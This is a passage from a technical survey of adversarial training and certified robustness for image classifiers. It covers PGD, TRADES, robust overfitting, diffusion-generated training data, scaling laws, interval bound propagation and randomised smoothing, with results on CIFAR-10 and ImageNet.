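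For a linear classifier, the maximum has an exact formula. An ℓ2 change of size $\varepsilon$ can lower the score of the correct class by at most $\varepsilon$ times the length of the weight vector. In the invented cat and dog problem, with one robust and one fragile input, the best linear classifier under an attack of size 0.2 gives the fragile input 0.58 times the weight of the robust one. It scores 85.5% on clean inputs and 79.6% under attack, compared with 98.7% and 9.0% for standard training and 89.2% and 76.1% for training with moderate noise.

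Updating the weights requires the gradient of the inner maximum, but the worst change to the input shifts as the weights do. Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient can be computed without accounting for this shift. Suppose change A raises the loss on a photograph to 2.0 and change B raises it to 1.5. A tiny step in the weights changes both losses slightly, but A is still the worst change, so the slope of the maximum equals the slope of the loss at A. Training can therefore attack the picture first and then treat the result as an ordinary training example. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues still found that the loss on attacked training pictures fell steadily.

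### The training loop and its cost

With Mądry and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10, one update works like this.

1. Draw a batch of training pictures with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed, and move every colour value to a random point within 8 levels of its original.
3. Calculate the input gradient, move every value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, and clip values that leave the permitted range. Do this 7 times.
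4. Run the attacked pictures through the network with their original labels, and calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
5. Update the weights, throw the attacked pictures away, and draw the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit from restarting PGD within one update, because each image gets a new starting point every time it appears.

Each of the $K$ attack steps needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more of each. An update therefore takes about $K+1$ times as much computation as in standard training, or 8 times for 7 steps. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that 7-step training on CIFAR-10 took 5,418 minutes and standard training took 780, a factor of 6.9. The rule's estimate is slightly too high, probably because an attack step needs no gradients for the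 weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put an update with 10 attack steps at 9 times the normal computation, where the rule gives 11.

### The results of 2017

On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% against a PGD attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, they trained narrow and wide networks on examples generated with either FGSM or PGD. Both designs had failed under attack when trained without adversarial examples.

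| Attack in training | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Narrow | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | Narrow | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on FGSM examples were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate its perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label, and a network can learn to use that information to classify the image instead of becoming robust to the perturbation. These networks had no robustness to PGD attacks.

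The wide network also did better when trained against PGD, by 8 points on clean pictures and 2 under attack. A robust classifier has to separate the whole boxes of permitted changes around the training pictures, not just the pictures themselves, which can take a much more complicated boundary. On MNIST, very small networks that would have learned the digits under standard training gave every digit the same label with PGD training.

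Later attacks lowered the CIFAR-10 figure a little. RobustBench gives Mądry and colleagues' method 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack.

### Reusing the gradients

Shafahi and colleagues removed most of the extra computation by using each backward pass twice. The pass that computes the weight gradients can also compute the input gradient with almost no extra work. Their "free" method trains on each batch $m$ times in a row, and each backward pass both updates the weights and moves the images one attack step further. The method divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total number of weight updates the same.

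| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, $m=2$ | 91.5% | 33.4% | 816 |
| Free, $m=4$ | 87.8% | 40.7% | 800 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 |
| Free, $m=10$ | 83.9% | 45.9% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.5% | 5,418 |

With $m=8$, the free method matched 7-step training under PGD in about a seventh of the time. It did slightly worse under AutoAttack, where RobustBench lists its accuracy as 41.47%. Shafahi and colleagues also used it to train an ImageNet network in about two days on four graphics processors, while other groups had used 53 or 128 for adversarial training on ImageNet.

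### One-step training and its sudden collapse

In 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter returned to FGSM but started its single step from a random point in the perturbation set. Each update takes only two forward and two backward passes. On RobustBench, their small network has 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than a percentage point below Mądry and colleagues' much larger one. A single step can therefore be enough, but the method can fail without warning.

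In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy against the one-step attack rises sharply at some point in training, often within one pass through the data, while accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero. The failure doesn't show in clean accuracy, which may even rise. Fast methods differ in the largest perturbation budget they can handle without this failure, as *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows for a large CIFAR-10 network. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

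| Budget | FGSM | FGSM, random start | N-FGSM | ℓp-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.8 / 74.7 | 90.6 / 71.5 | 89.3 / 73.1 | 89.0 / 76.1 |
| 4/255 | 87.9 / 61.6 | 86.6 / 54.9 | 86.3 / 59.8 | 85.7 / 62.1 |
| 16/255 | 74.6 / 0.0 | 69.2 / 0.0 | 52.9 / 22.5 | 58.4 / 25.9 |

At 16/255, a developer who looked only at clean accuracy would choose plain FGSM, which has no robustness at all.

The collapse happens because plain FGSM takes a single full-length step, so with a budget of 8 levels it produces only pictures at the edge of the perturbation set. The network can then lower its training loss by making the loss low at the original picture and at the edge but high in between. If the loss is 0.2 at the original, 3 at a distance of 4 levels and 0.3 at 8 levels, FGSM training has almost nothing left to correct. PGD takes small steps, so it can stop at 4 levels, where the loss is high. For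 small budgets the loss is usually nearly linear across the set, so the single step is a good attack.

Several measures prevent the collapse or limit the damage:

- N-FGSM adds stronger noise before the step and does not clip the result back into the budget, so the training pictures lie at many different distances from the originals.
- The method ℓp-FGSM uses no noise. It replaces the ℓ∞ limit with a softer one, so that colour values with small gradients change less than those with large ones.
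- GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion published in 2020, penalises bending directly. It adds $\lambda\,(1-\cos(g,g'))$ to the loss, where $g$ is the input gradient at the picture and $g'$ is the gradient at a random point nearby. The term is zero when the two gradients point the same way. It requires double backpropagation, which uses up part of the time that one-step training saves.
- Whatever the method, the developer can run a short PGD attack on a few hundred pictures after each pass through the data, and go back to saved weights if accuracy drops suddenly.

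A network that avoids the collapse still needs to be tested against a strong attack. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the ℓp-FGSM network was 51.3% accurate under 50 steps of PGD but 42.4% accurate under AutoAttack.

### TRADES and the weight β

Mądry and colleagues' objective uses only attacked pictures, so the developer cannot choose how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds this choice. It starts from the fact that a picture can fail under attack in two ways. Either the network already gets the clean picture wrong, or it gets the clean picture right but a permitted change alters the answer. TRADES gives each kind of failure its own term:

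$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p(x)$ and $p(x+\delta)$ are the network's probabilities for the clean picture and the altered one. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second is a consistency loss like the one in AugMix, except that it compares the clean picture with its worst altered copy instead of random ones. The attack searches for the change that moves the probabilities furthest, without using the correct label. The divergence is at its minimum at the clean picture, so its gradient there is zero and the attack has to start slightly away from that point.

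The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily the training loss penalises disagreement between the network's predictions on clean and attacked inputs. Suppose a network that tells cats from dogs can end up in one of two states on a photograph of a cat. In the confident state, it gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the clean photograph and 0.6 under attack. In the cautious state, it gives 0.7 and 0.6.

| State | Total loss, $\beta=1$ | Total loss, $\beta=6$ |
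|---|---|---|
| Confident (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| Cautious (0.7 and 0.6) | 0.38 | 0.49 |

At $\beta=1$, training favours the confident state, but at $\beta=6$ it strongly favours the cautious one, which trades confidence on clean pictures for agreement. A higher $\beta$ therefore usually lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy, but only up to a point. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) varied $\beta$ for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Raising it from 2 to 6 cut clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, while accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 71.3% at $\beta=3$ and then fell to 70.7%. Earlier researchers had found $\beta=5$ to be best for WideResNets, the wide convolutional networks that long dominated this field, so developers need to tune $\beta$ for each design.

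### Robust overfitting

RobustBench lists robust accuracy of 53.08% for TRADES and 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' method on the same architecture. Much of this kind of gain may come from the choice of when to stop training. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 that robust accuracy on test images usually peaks soon after training first reduces its step size, then declines as training continues, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. They found this on four image datasets and for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. Stopping at the peak matched the gains of almost all improved methods published up to then.

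Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) point out in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that clean accuracy stays stable while robust accuracy declines, so only an attack on held-out images reveals the decline. This robust overfitting differs from the collapse of one-step training in that it is gradual, also happens with strong attacks, and leaves the network with much of its robustness.

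The average loss of Mądry and colleagues' wide network on attacked training pictures fell to 0.0218, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct label, but the network classified fewer than half of the attacked test pictures correctly. A network with enough weights can memorise the training pictures together with the boxes of allowed perturbations around them, and the boxes around 50,000 training pictures don't cover most of the boxes around other pictures.

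The simplest of the four main remedies is to hold back some training pictures, attack them regularly, and keep the weights that score best. Wang, Pang and colleagues, whose 2023 recipe many later groups adopted, hold back 1,024 pictures and run 40 steps of PGD on them after every pass through the training data. With so few pictures, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the choice between similar sets of weights is partly luck.

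The second remedy averages the weights over time. After every update, the training program moves a second copy of the weights, $\bar\theta$, slightly towards the current ones:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With the common value $\tau=0.995$, the averaged copy of the weights mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. Each update fits quirks of its own batch, and averaging cancels much of this effect. Developers test and deploy the averaged copy.

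Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, also attacks the weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The weight change $v$ is limited to a small fraction of each layer's weight norm, typically 0.5%. After perturbing the images, the training algorithm changes the weights by one step that raises the loss, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and applies it to the original weights. This requires one more forward and backward pass per update. It pushes training towards flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. On RobustBench, the method reaches 56.17% robust accuracy with the same architecture as TRADES.

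The most effective remedy is more data.

### Training on generated pictures

Developers can generate as many labelled pictures as they want with diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by removing noise step by step. They train the model on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs and then generate pictures of a given class, so the method needs no new photographs. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated pictures used to train a vision transformer, drawing them from a pool of 50 million.

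| Generated share | Clean | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 73.5% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Training with generated images raised clean accuracy by 17 percentage points and robust accuracy by almost as much. Training on generated images alone worked nearly as well as the best mixture of real and generated images. The pool of generated images was large enough that Wu and colleagues could skip early stopping and use the final weights.

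The amount of generated data matters for convolutional networks too. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, a 28-layer WideResNet reached 63.35% accuracy under AutoAttack with 1 million generated images and 67.31% with 20 million, although the second network also trained six times as long. RobustBench lists 59.53% for the same architecture trained with extra unlabelled real images.

Nobody has fully explained why pictures from a generator that saw only the original dataset help adversarial training so much. The usual explanation is that better generators produce more realistic pictures, but Huang and colleagues doubt that realism is the most important factor. They note that generated pictures are easier to classify than real ones, and found that networks trained on them can separate the classes using fewer internal directions.

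### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more data and larger networks can take this approach. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. The pictures came from seven generator settings of different quality, and they measured quality by FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is 0 when they match. In all, the experiments took more than $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. They then fitted a formula for the test loss under attack:

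$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. $E$ is the loss that remains with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Lower-quality pictures change $B$ and raise $E$, so generating more pictures cannot fully make up for a bad generator.

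Training takes about $7822\,N D$ operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the amount of training data, against $6\,N D$ in the usual rule for language models. With this constraint, the formula gives the best way to split a fixed computing budget between network size and data. When the generated images are good, the two should grow at about the same rate, so with four times the computation, both the number of weights and the number of images should roughly double.

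By this rule, the previous record network was too big for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their largest run, with 500 million training pictures, reached 73.71% on attacked pictures and 93.68% on clean ones. Developers who care about speed in use can choose an even smaller network, since one half the best size needs only about 10% more training to reach the same loss.

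The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated pictures. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. This is roughly a billion times the computation of the 73.71% run, so the figure is extrapolated very far. But even if it is a thousand times too high, scaling up alone would still be impractical. The estimate applies to the WideResNets and training methods of 2024, and better ones could reduce the computation needed.

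### Attacked pictures that lose their class

To find out why the ceiling lies below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions.

The three people averaged about 64% on the attacked pictures, 25 points lower than on the originals. If they had labelled the other 7,371 test pictures correctly, they would have scored 90.46% on the whole attacked test set, close to the predicted ceiling. The study counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers recognised its class, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule 727 pictures were invalid, more than 7% of the test set. Some showed nothing recognisable. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people made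 the same mistake, because the attack had made the picture look like another animal or vehicle.

These changes alter the correct answer, so by definition they aren't input perturbations. The budget of 8/255 is therefore too large for some of these small pictures. Without the invalid pictures, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so invalid pictures explain the ceiling but not why the network does worse than people.

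The study is small, and the labellers knew what they were looking at. The count also depends on the network. An attack on a standard network mostly adds what looks like noise, but Shafahi and colleagues found that strong attacks on adversarially trained networks produce pictures that resemble the wrong class. An attack has to change the content of a picture more to fool a more robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues also saw early signs that attacks during training create invalid pictures, which would teach the network some wrong labels.

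### Methods from 2026

Huang and colleagues use the diffusion model both to generate training pictures and to provide a target for the classifier's internal values. During adversarial training, an extra loss term pulls the classifier's representation of each attacked picture towards the diffusion model's representation of the same picture with a little noise added. The diffusion model stays frozen, and the developer discards it after training, so the finished classifier is no slower.

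The table compares networks with and without the extra term on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Generated pictures | Network | Clean, without and with | Attacked, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.6%, 89.2% | 55.3%, 57.7% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.1%, 92.3% | 63.4%, 64.1% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4%, 93.2% | 67.3%, 67.9% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 94.4%, 95.1% | 71.3%, 72.0% |

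The extra term helps most when the network trains without generated pictures. With them, it adds less than a point of accuracy under attack, and longer training can provide some of that gain without the term. With 1 million generated pictures, the network without the term reached 63.96% under attack when it trained twice as long. The term's remaining advantage was 0.13 points under attack and almost a full point on clean pictures. On ImageNet, the term added 2.1 points under attack for a convolutional network and 0.65 for a transformer.

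Two further controls support the explanation. The diffusion model learns from noisy pictures, so the benefit could come from the noise alone. Huang and colleagues therefore trained the same encoder to classify noisy pictures and used its representations as the target. Accuracy under attack was 62.62%, compared with 63.35% without any target. They also adversarially trained the diffusion model's own encoder as the classifier. This took longer per pass and gave 55.76%, compared with 57.71% for the separate classifier with the extra term.

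Other methods of 2026 change the network's signals or weights. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a module that strengthens some internal signals and weakens others. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with this module was 4.99 points more accurate under a combination of attacks than the same network after plain adversarial training, and modestly less accurate on clean pictures. *S2O* treats the weights as random quantities and adds a term that depends on how they vary together. It was tested on transformers pretrained on ImageNet and then trained for 40 passes. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.2 points for one transformer and 3.4 for another, compared with ordinary adversarial training of the same transformers. Both papers start from fairly weak baselines, and it is unclear how much of these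 gains would remain with 50 million generated pictures.

### The strongest results as of late 2026

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the highest published accuracies under AutoAttack lie around 75%.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| ViT-L/2, Wu and colleagues (2025) | 95.76% | 74.97% | no other result |
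| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| ViT-B/2, Huang and colleagues (2026) | 95.13% | 72.03% | no other result |

MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network to remove small deviations of internal values from their average. The operation also disturbs the gradients that attacks rely on. When testers replaced it with a smooth substitute while calculating gradients, accuracy under attack fell to 73.10%, below that of the same network without MeanSparse. The same happened with a second CIFAR-10 network. On RobustBench, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 also fell, from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the original network's 42.67%.

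The best result is therefore probably Wu and colleagues' 74.97%. Their transformer and Bartoldson and colleagues' best network each trained on 500 million pictures, counting repeats, but the transformer was 1.3 percentage points more accurate under attack and 2.1 points more accurate on clean pictures. Wu and colleagues also report 44.07% on CIFAR-100, the highest figure apart from MeanSparse's. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking still put Bartoldson and colleagues first in April 2026 and had no entry from after 2024, so it is no longer complete.

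On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, *VanillaBench* lists a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse as the most robust network on RobustBench, with 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack and 78.80% on clean images. Given the results on the two smaller datasets, the 62.12% is probably too high. The ranking also draws heavily on a few networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models of February 2025, and seven of them were either one of two networks, a smaller version of one, or a model built on one.

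Wang, Li and colleagues reported a higher result, not included in the ranking, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). They first trained a very large vision transformer on about a billion captioned web pictures, using small images and weak attacks, and then continued with full-size images and stronger attacks. The model reached about 71% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget. Extra real pictures thus improved robustness on ImageNet, as generated pictures had on CIFAR-10, but few developers can afford the computing.

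## Training for a proven guarantee

An adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, and it drops whenever someone finds a better attack. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a network's classification of a handwritten 8, using 200 steps of PGD, 10 random restarts and a budget of 0.1, and the network still classified it as an 8. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same budget that made the network classify it as a 2.

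A certificate rules out such a change for one input. It is a proof that the network gives the same answer for every change in the perturbation set:

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)\quad\text{for all }\delta\in\Delta$$

The proof follows from the network's arithmetic rather than a list of attacks, so it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. It doesn't show that the network's answer is correct, so certified accuracy counts an input only if the proof succeeds and the answer is correct.

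Verification programs search for such proofs in two ways. Exact methods decide every case given enough time, but the problem is NP-hard, and their worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Conservative methods calculate a range that contains every output the network can produce under the allowed perturbations. If every output in the range gives the same answer, they issue a certificate. Otherwise, they reach no conclusion.

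Verifiers can certify very few predictions of adversarially trained networks. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) ran a verifier for up to 600 seconds on each of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images. A network trained with PGD at 2/255 had 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on the whole test set, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the 500 images. At 8/255, the figures were 41.6% and 0%. Developers who want proofs have to train the network so that it can be verified.

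### Interval bound propagation

The simplest conservative method, interval bound propagation (IBP), tracks a range for every value in the network. Each range has a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$. At the input, the centre is the original colour value and the radius is the budget $\varepsilon$. A linear layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ turns these into

$$\mu' = W\mu + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the weights without their signs. The second formula assumes that every input moves to whichever end of its range pushes the output furthest. A ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of the range. At the last layer, the method compares the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible score of every other label.

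Suppose a network has two inputs, $x=(1.0,\,0.5)$, each of which can be perturbed by up to 0.1. Its hidden units are $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, and its output is $h_2-h_1$.

| Value | Centre | Radius | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| $h_1$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| $h_2$ | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
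| $h_2-h_1$ | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 |

The true range is narrower. Both hidden sums stay positive, so the ReLUs change nothing and the output is $(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)=2x_2$, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. IBP gets its lower bound of 0.6 by combining the lowest $h_2$, which needs $x_1=0.9$, with the highest $h_1$, which needs $x_1=1.1$. No single input can give both, but IBP bounds each unit separately and ignores that they depend on the same input.

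*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) states this loss exactly for two linear layers. The true radius is $|W_2W_1|\,\varepsilon$, while IBP gives $|W_2||W_1|\,\varepsilon$. In the example, $W_2W_1$ is $(0,\,2)$, so the true radius is 0.2, and $|W_2||W_1|$ is $(2,\,2)$, so IBP gives 0.4.

The error compounds with depth. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear and convolutional layers multiply the radius by 10 to 100, while a ReLU layer roughly halves it in the simplest case. Even at the low end, a budget of 8/255 grows to a radius of about 8 after three linear layers with ReLUs between them.

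Gowal and colleagues train directly on these ranges. Their loss is

$$\kappa\,L\big(z,y\big)+(1-\kappa)\,L\big(\hat z(\varepsilon),y\big)$$

Here $z$ holds the scores for the clean picture, and $\hat z(\varepsilon)$ holds the worst scores that the ranges allow. Training starts with $\kappa=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$, then slowly lowers $\kappa$ to one half and raises $\varepsilon$ to its target, because starting with $\varepsilon$ at its target makes training unstable. Calculating the ranges takes about as much computation as two forward passes, far less than a PGD attack. In 2018 the method raised the best certified accuracy of a single network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 21.8% to 32.0%.

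### Why loose bounds cost accuracy

Suppose the small network's output is the correct label's score minus the score of the only other label. The cross-entropy loss is then 0.313 on the clean input, 0.371 at the true worst-case output of 0.8, and 0.437 at the IBP limit of 0.6. Training on the IBP limit penalises the network for twice as much sensitivity as it has. It even penalises the weights on $x_1$, although the output doesn't depend on $x_1$.

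A network can lower this penalty by shrinking its weights, which weakens the features that separate the classes, or by avoiding signals that cancel. For example, a single unit that computes $2x_2$ directly has an exact IBP range of 0.8 to 1.2. Training on IBP ranges therefore produces networks whose ranges are fairly tight, but these networks can represent fewer functions and are less accurate on clean inputs.

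Training on tighter bounds has consistently given worse results than training on looser ones. In 2021 Jovanović and colleagues traced this to the way tighter bounds change abruptly as the weights change, which makes the loss hard to minimise.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

An attack underestimates the worst-case loss and IBP overestimates it, so most recent methods train on a value in between. The training loss then no longer bounds the true worst case, but it doesn't have to, because a verifier produces the proofs after training. Current verifiers are much more precise than IBP. When they cannot decide a case, they split it in two, assuming a particular ReLU is on in one half and off in the other, and bound each half separately.

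Müller and colleagues' method, SABR, calculates IBP ranges for only a small box within the perturbation set:

1. Run a PGD attack to find a harmful point.
2. Choose a box whose radius is a fraction $\lambda$ of the budget.
3. Centre it on the harmful point, and shift it just enough to fit inside the perturbation set.
4. Run IBP on this box and train on the resulting loss.

In the small network, the attack lowers $x_2$ to 0.4. With $\lambda=0.2$ the box has radius 0.02 and centre $(1.0,\,0.42)$, and IBP gives an output range of 0.76 to 0.92. The loss at 0.76 is 0.384, close to the true worst case of 0.371. Small boxes help even more in deep networks because the radius after a ReLU layer grows more than proportionally with the radius before it, as Müller and colleagues prove under a realistic assumption about the signals.

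De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, do without the box. Their MTL-IBP method averages the two losses:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L(\theta,x_{\text{adv}},y)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}(\theta,x,y)$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, the loss in the small network is again 0.384. The method approaches adversarial training as $\alpha$ nears 0, which makes the network accurate but nearly impossible to verify, and it approaches IBP as $\alpha$ nears 1. The best $\alpha$ depends on the verifier, since a less precise one needs networks with tighter ranges.

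De Palma and colleagues also tested the usual assumption that a training loss closer to the true worst case gives a better network, and found that it often did not. It was important to have a setting that moves the loss smoothly between the two extremes, but the exact formula made little difference.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are hard to verify, but they are much more accurate than certified networks of the same design. Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained network as a teacher for a student with the same architecture. The student learns to imitate the teacher, while an interval bound propagation (IBP) term in the training loss keeps the student verifiable.

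De Palma's CC-Dist pulls the student's values just before the last layer, both under attack and at the ends of their IBP ranges, towards the teacher's values on the clean picture. At 2/255, this raised average clean accuracy over six training runs from 79.8% to 81.6% and average certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point, and the change in certified accuracy was smaller than the variation between runs.

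Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare the outputs instead. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The first term of the loss trains the student to give the attacked picture the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. In ordinary adversarial training, the loss keeps falling as the correct label's lead over the others grows, but this term is smallest at a finite lead set by the teacher's confidence. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes training smoother.

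The AD-CERT paper reports a lead of up to 5.4 points in certified accuracy over CC-Dist when both methods use the same teacher and AD-CERT's settings. With De Palma's own teacher and tuning, CC-Dist reaches 64.6% at 2/255, and the lead shrinks to about half a point.

### Comparing certified training methods

Clean and certified accuracy trade off against each other, so a single pair of numbers gives little information about a method. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore map the whole trade-off. For each method, they used an optimiser to test 300 combinations of settings and kept those that no other combination beat on both measures. *CTBENCH* (2024) had already found that the advantage of newer methods shrinks considerably when the older ones are trained on a fair schedule and carefully tuned.

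The table lists one good combination per method from Kaulen and colleagues alongside the distillation results, all for CIFAR-10 and the same seven-layer design. The first row is De Palma's teacher, whose certified accuracy was measured on only 500 images.

| Method | Source | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | De Palma | 88.23% | 1.2% | 78.16% | 0.0% |
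| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 71.40% | 55.54% | 52.59% | 35.09% |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 81.96% | 64.11% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

At 2/255, mixing attacks with bounds clearly helped, gaining about 9 points over IBP. Distillation's contribution is less clear, because a well-tuned SABR network without a teacher nearly matches CC-Dist. The comparison favours SABR somewhat, since its figure is the best of many trials and CC-Dist's is an average. Even so, equal tuning could remove much of the teacher's benefit.

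At 8/255, the five certified methods are within one point of each other in certified accuracy. A well-tuned version of the 2018 method is as good as most later methods. AD-CERT's 0.8-point lead over CC-Dist is hard to distinguish from chance, since De Palma's average for CC-Dist has a margin of error of half a point and Melis and colleagues got 35.60% from AD-CERT in a second experiment.

All of these numbers are probably a little too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings for their main comparison on the test set, as is common in this field, to match earlier work. When they chose the settings on held-back training pictures instead, almost all the results were worse. Verification also takes a lot of computation. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, checking the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and did not change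 the ranking.

Larger images remain difficult. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with a perturbation budget of only 1/255, Gowal and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 6.1% in 2018. CC-Dist reaches 14.1%, with a clean accuracy of 28.6%.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids calculating ranges through the network, so it works with networks of any size and design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replace the network's single answer with a vote. They add Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ to many copies of the picture, run the network on each copy, and output the most common label. If the winning label has a probability $p$ above one half on noisy copies, the vote cannot change for any change to the picture with an ℓ2 size below

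$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The proof considers what an attacker can do to the vote. Changing the picture by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The only known fact about the network is that it labels 99% of the original cloud "cat", so Cohen and colleagues ask which network with that property would lose the most votes. The answer is one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. Its vote share for "cat" after the shift is

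$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

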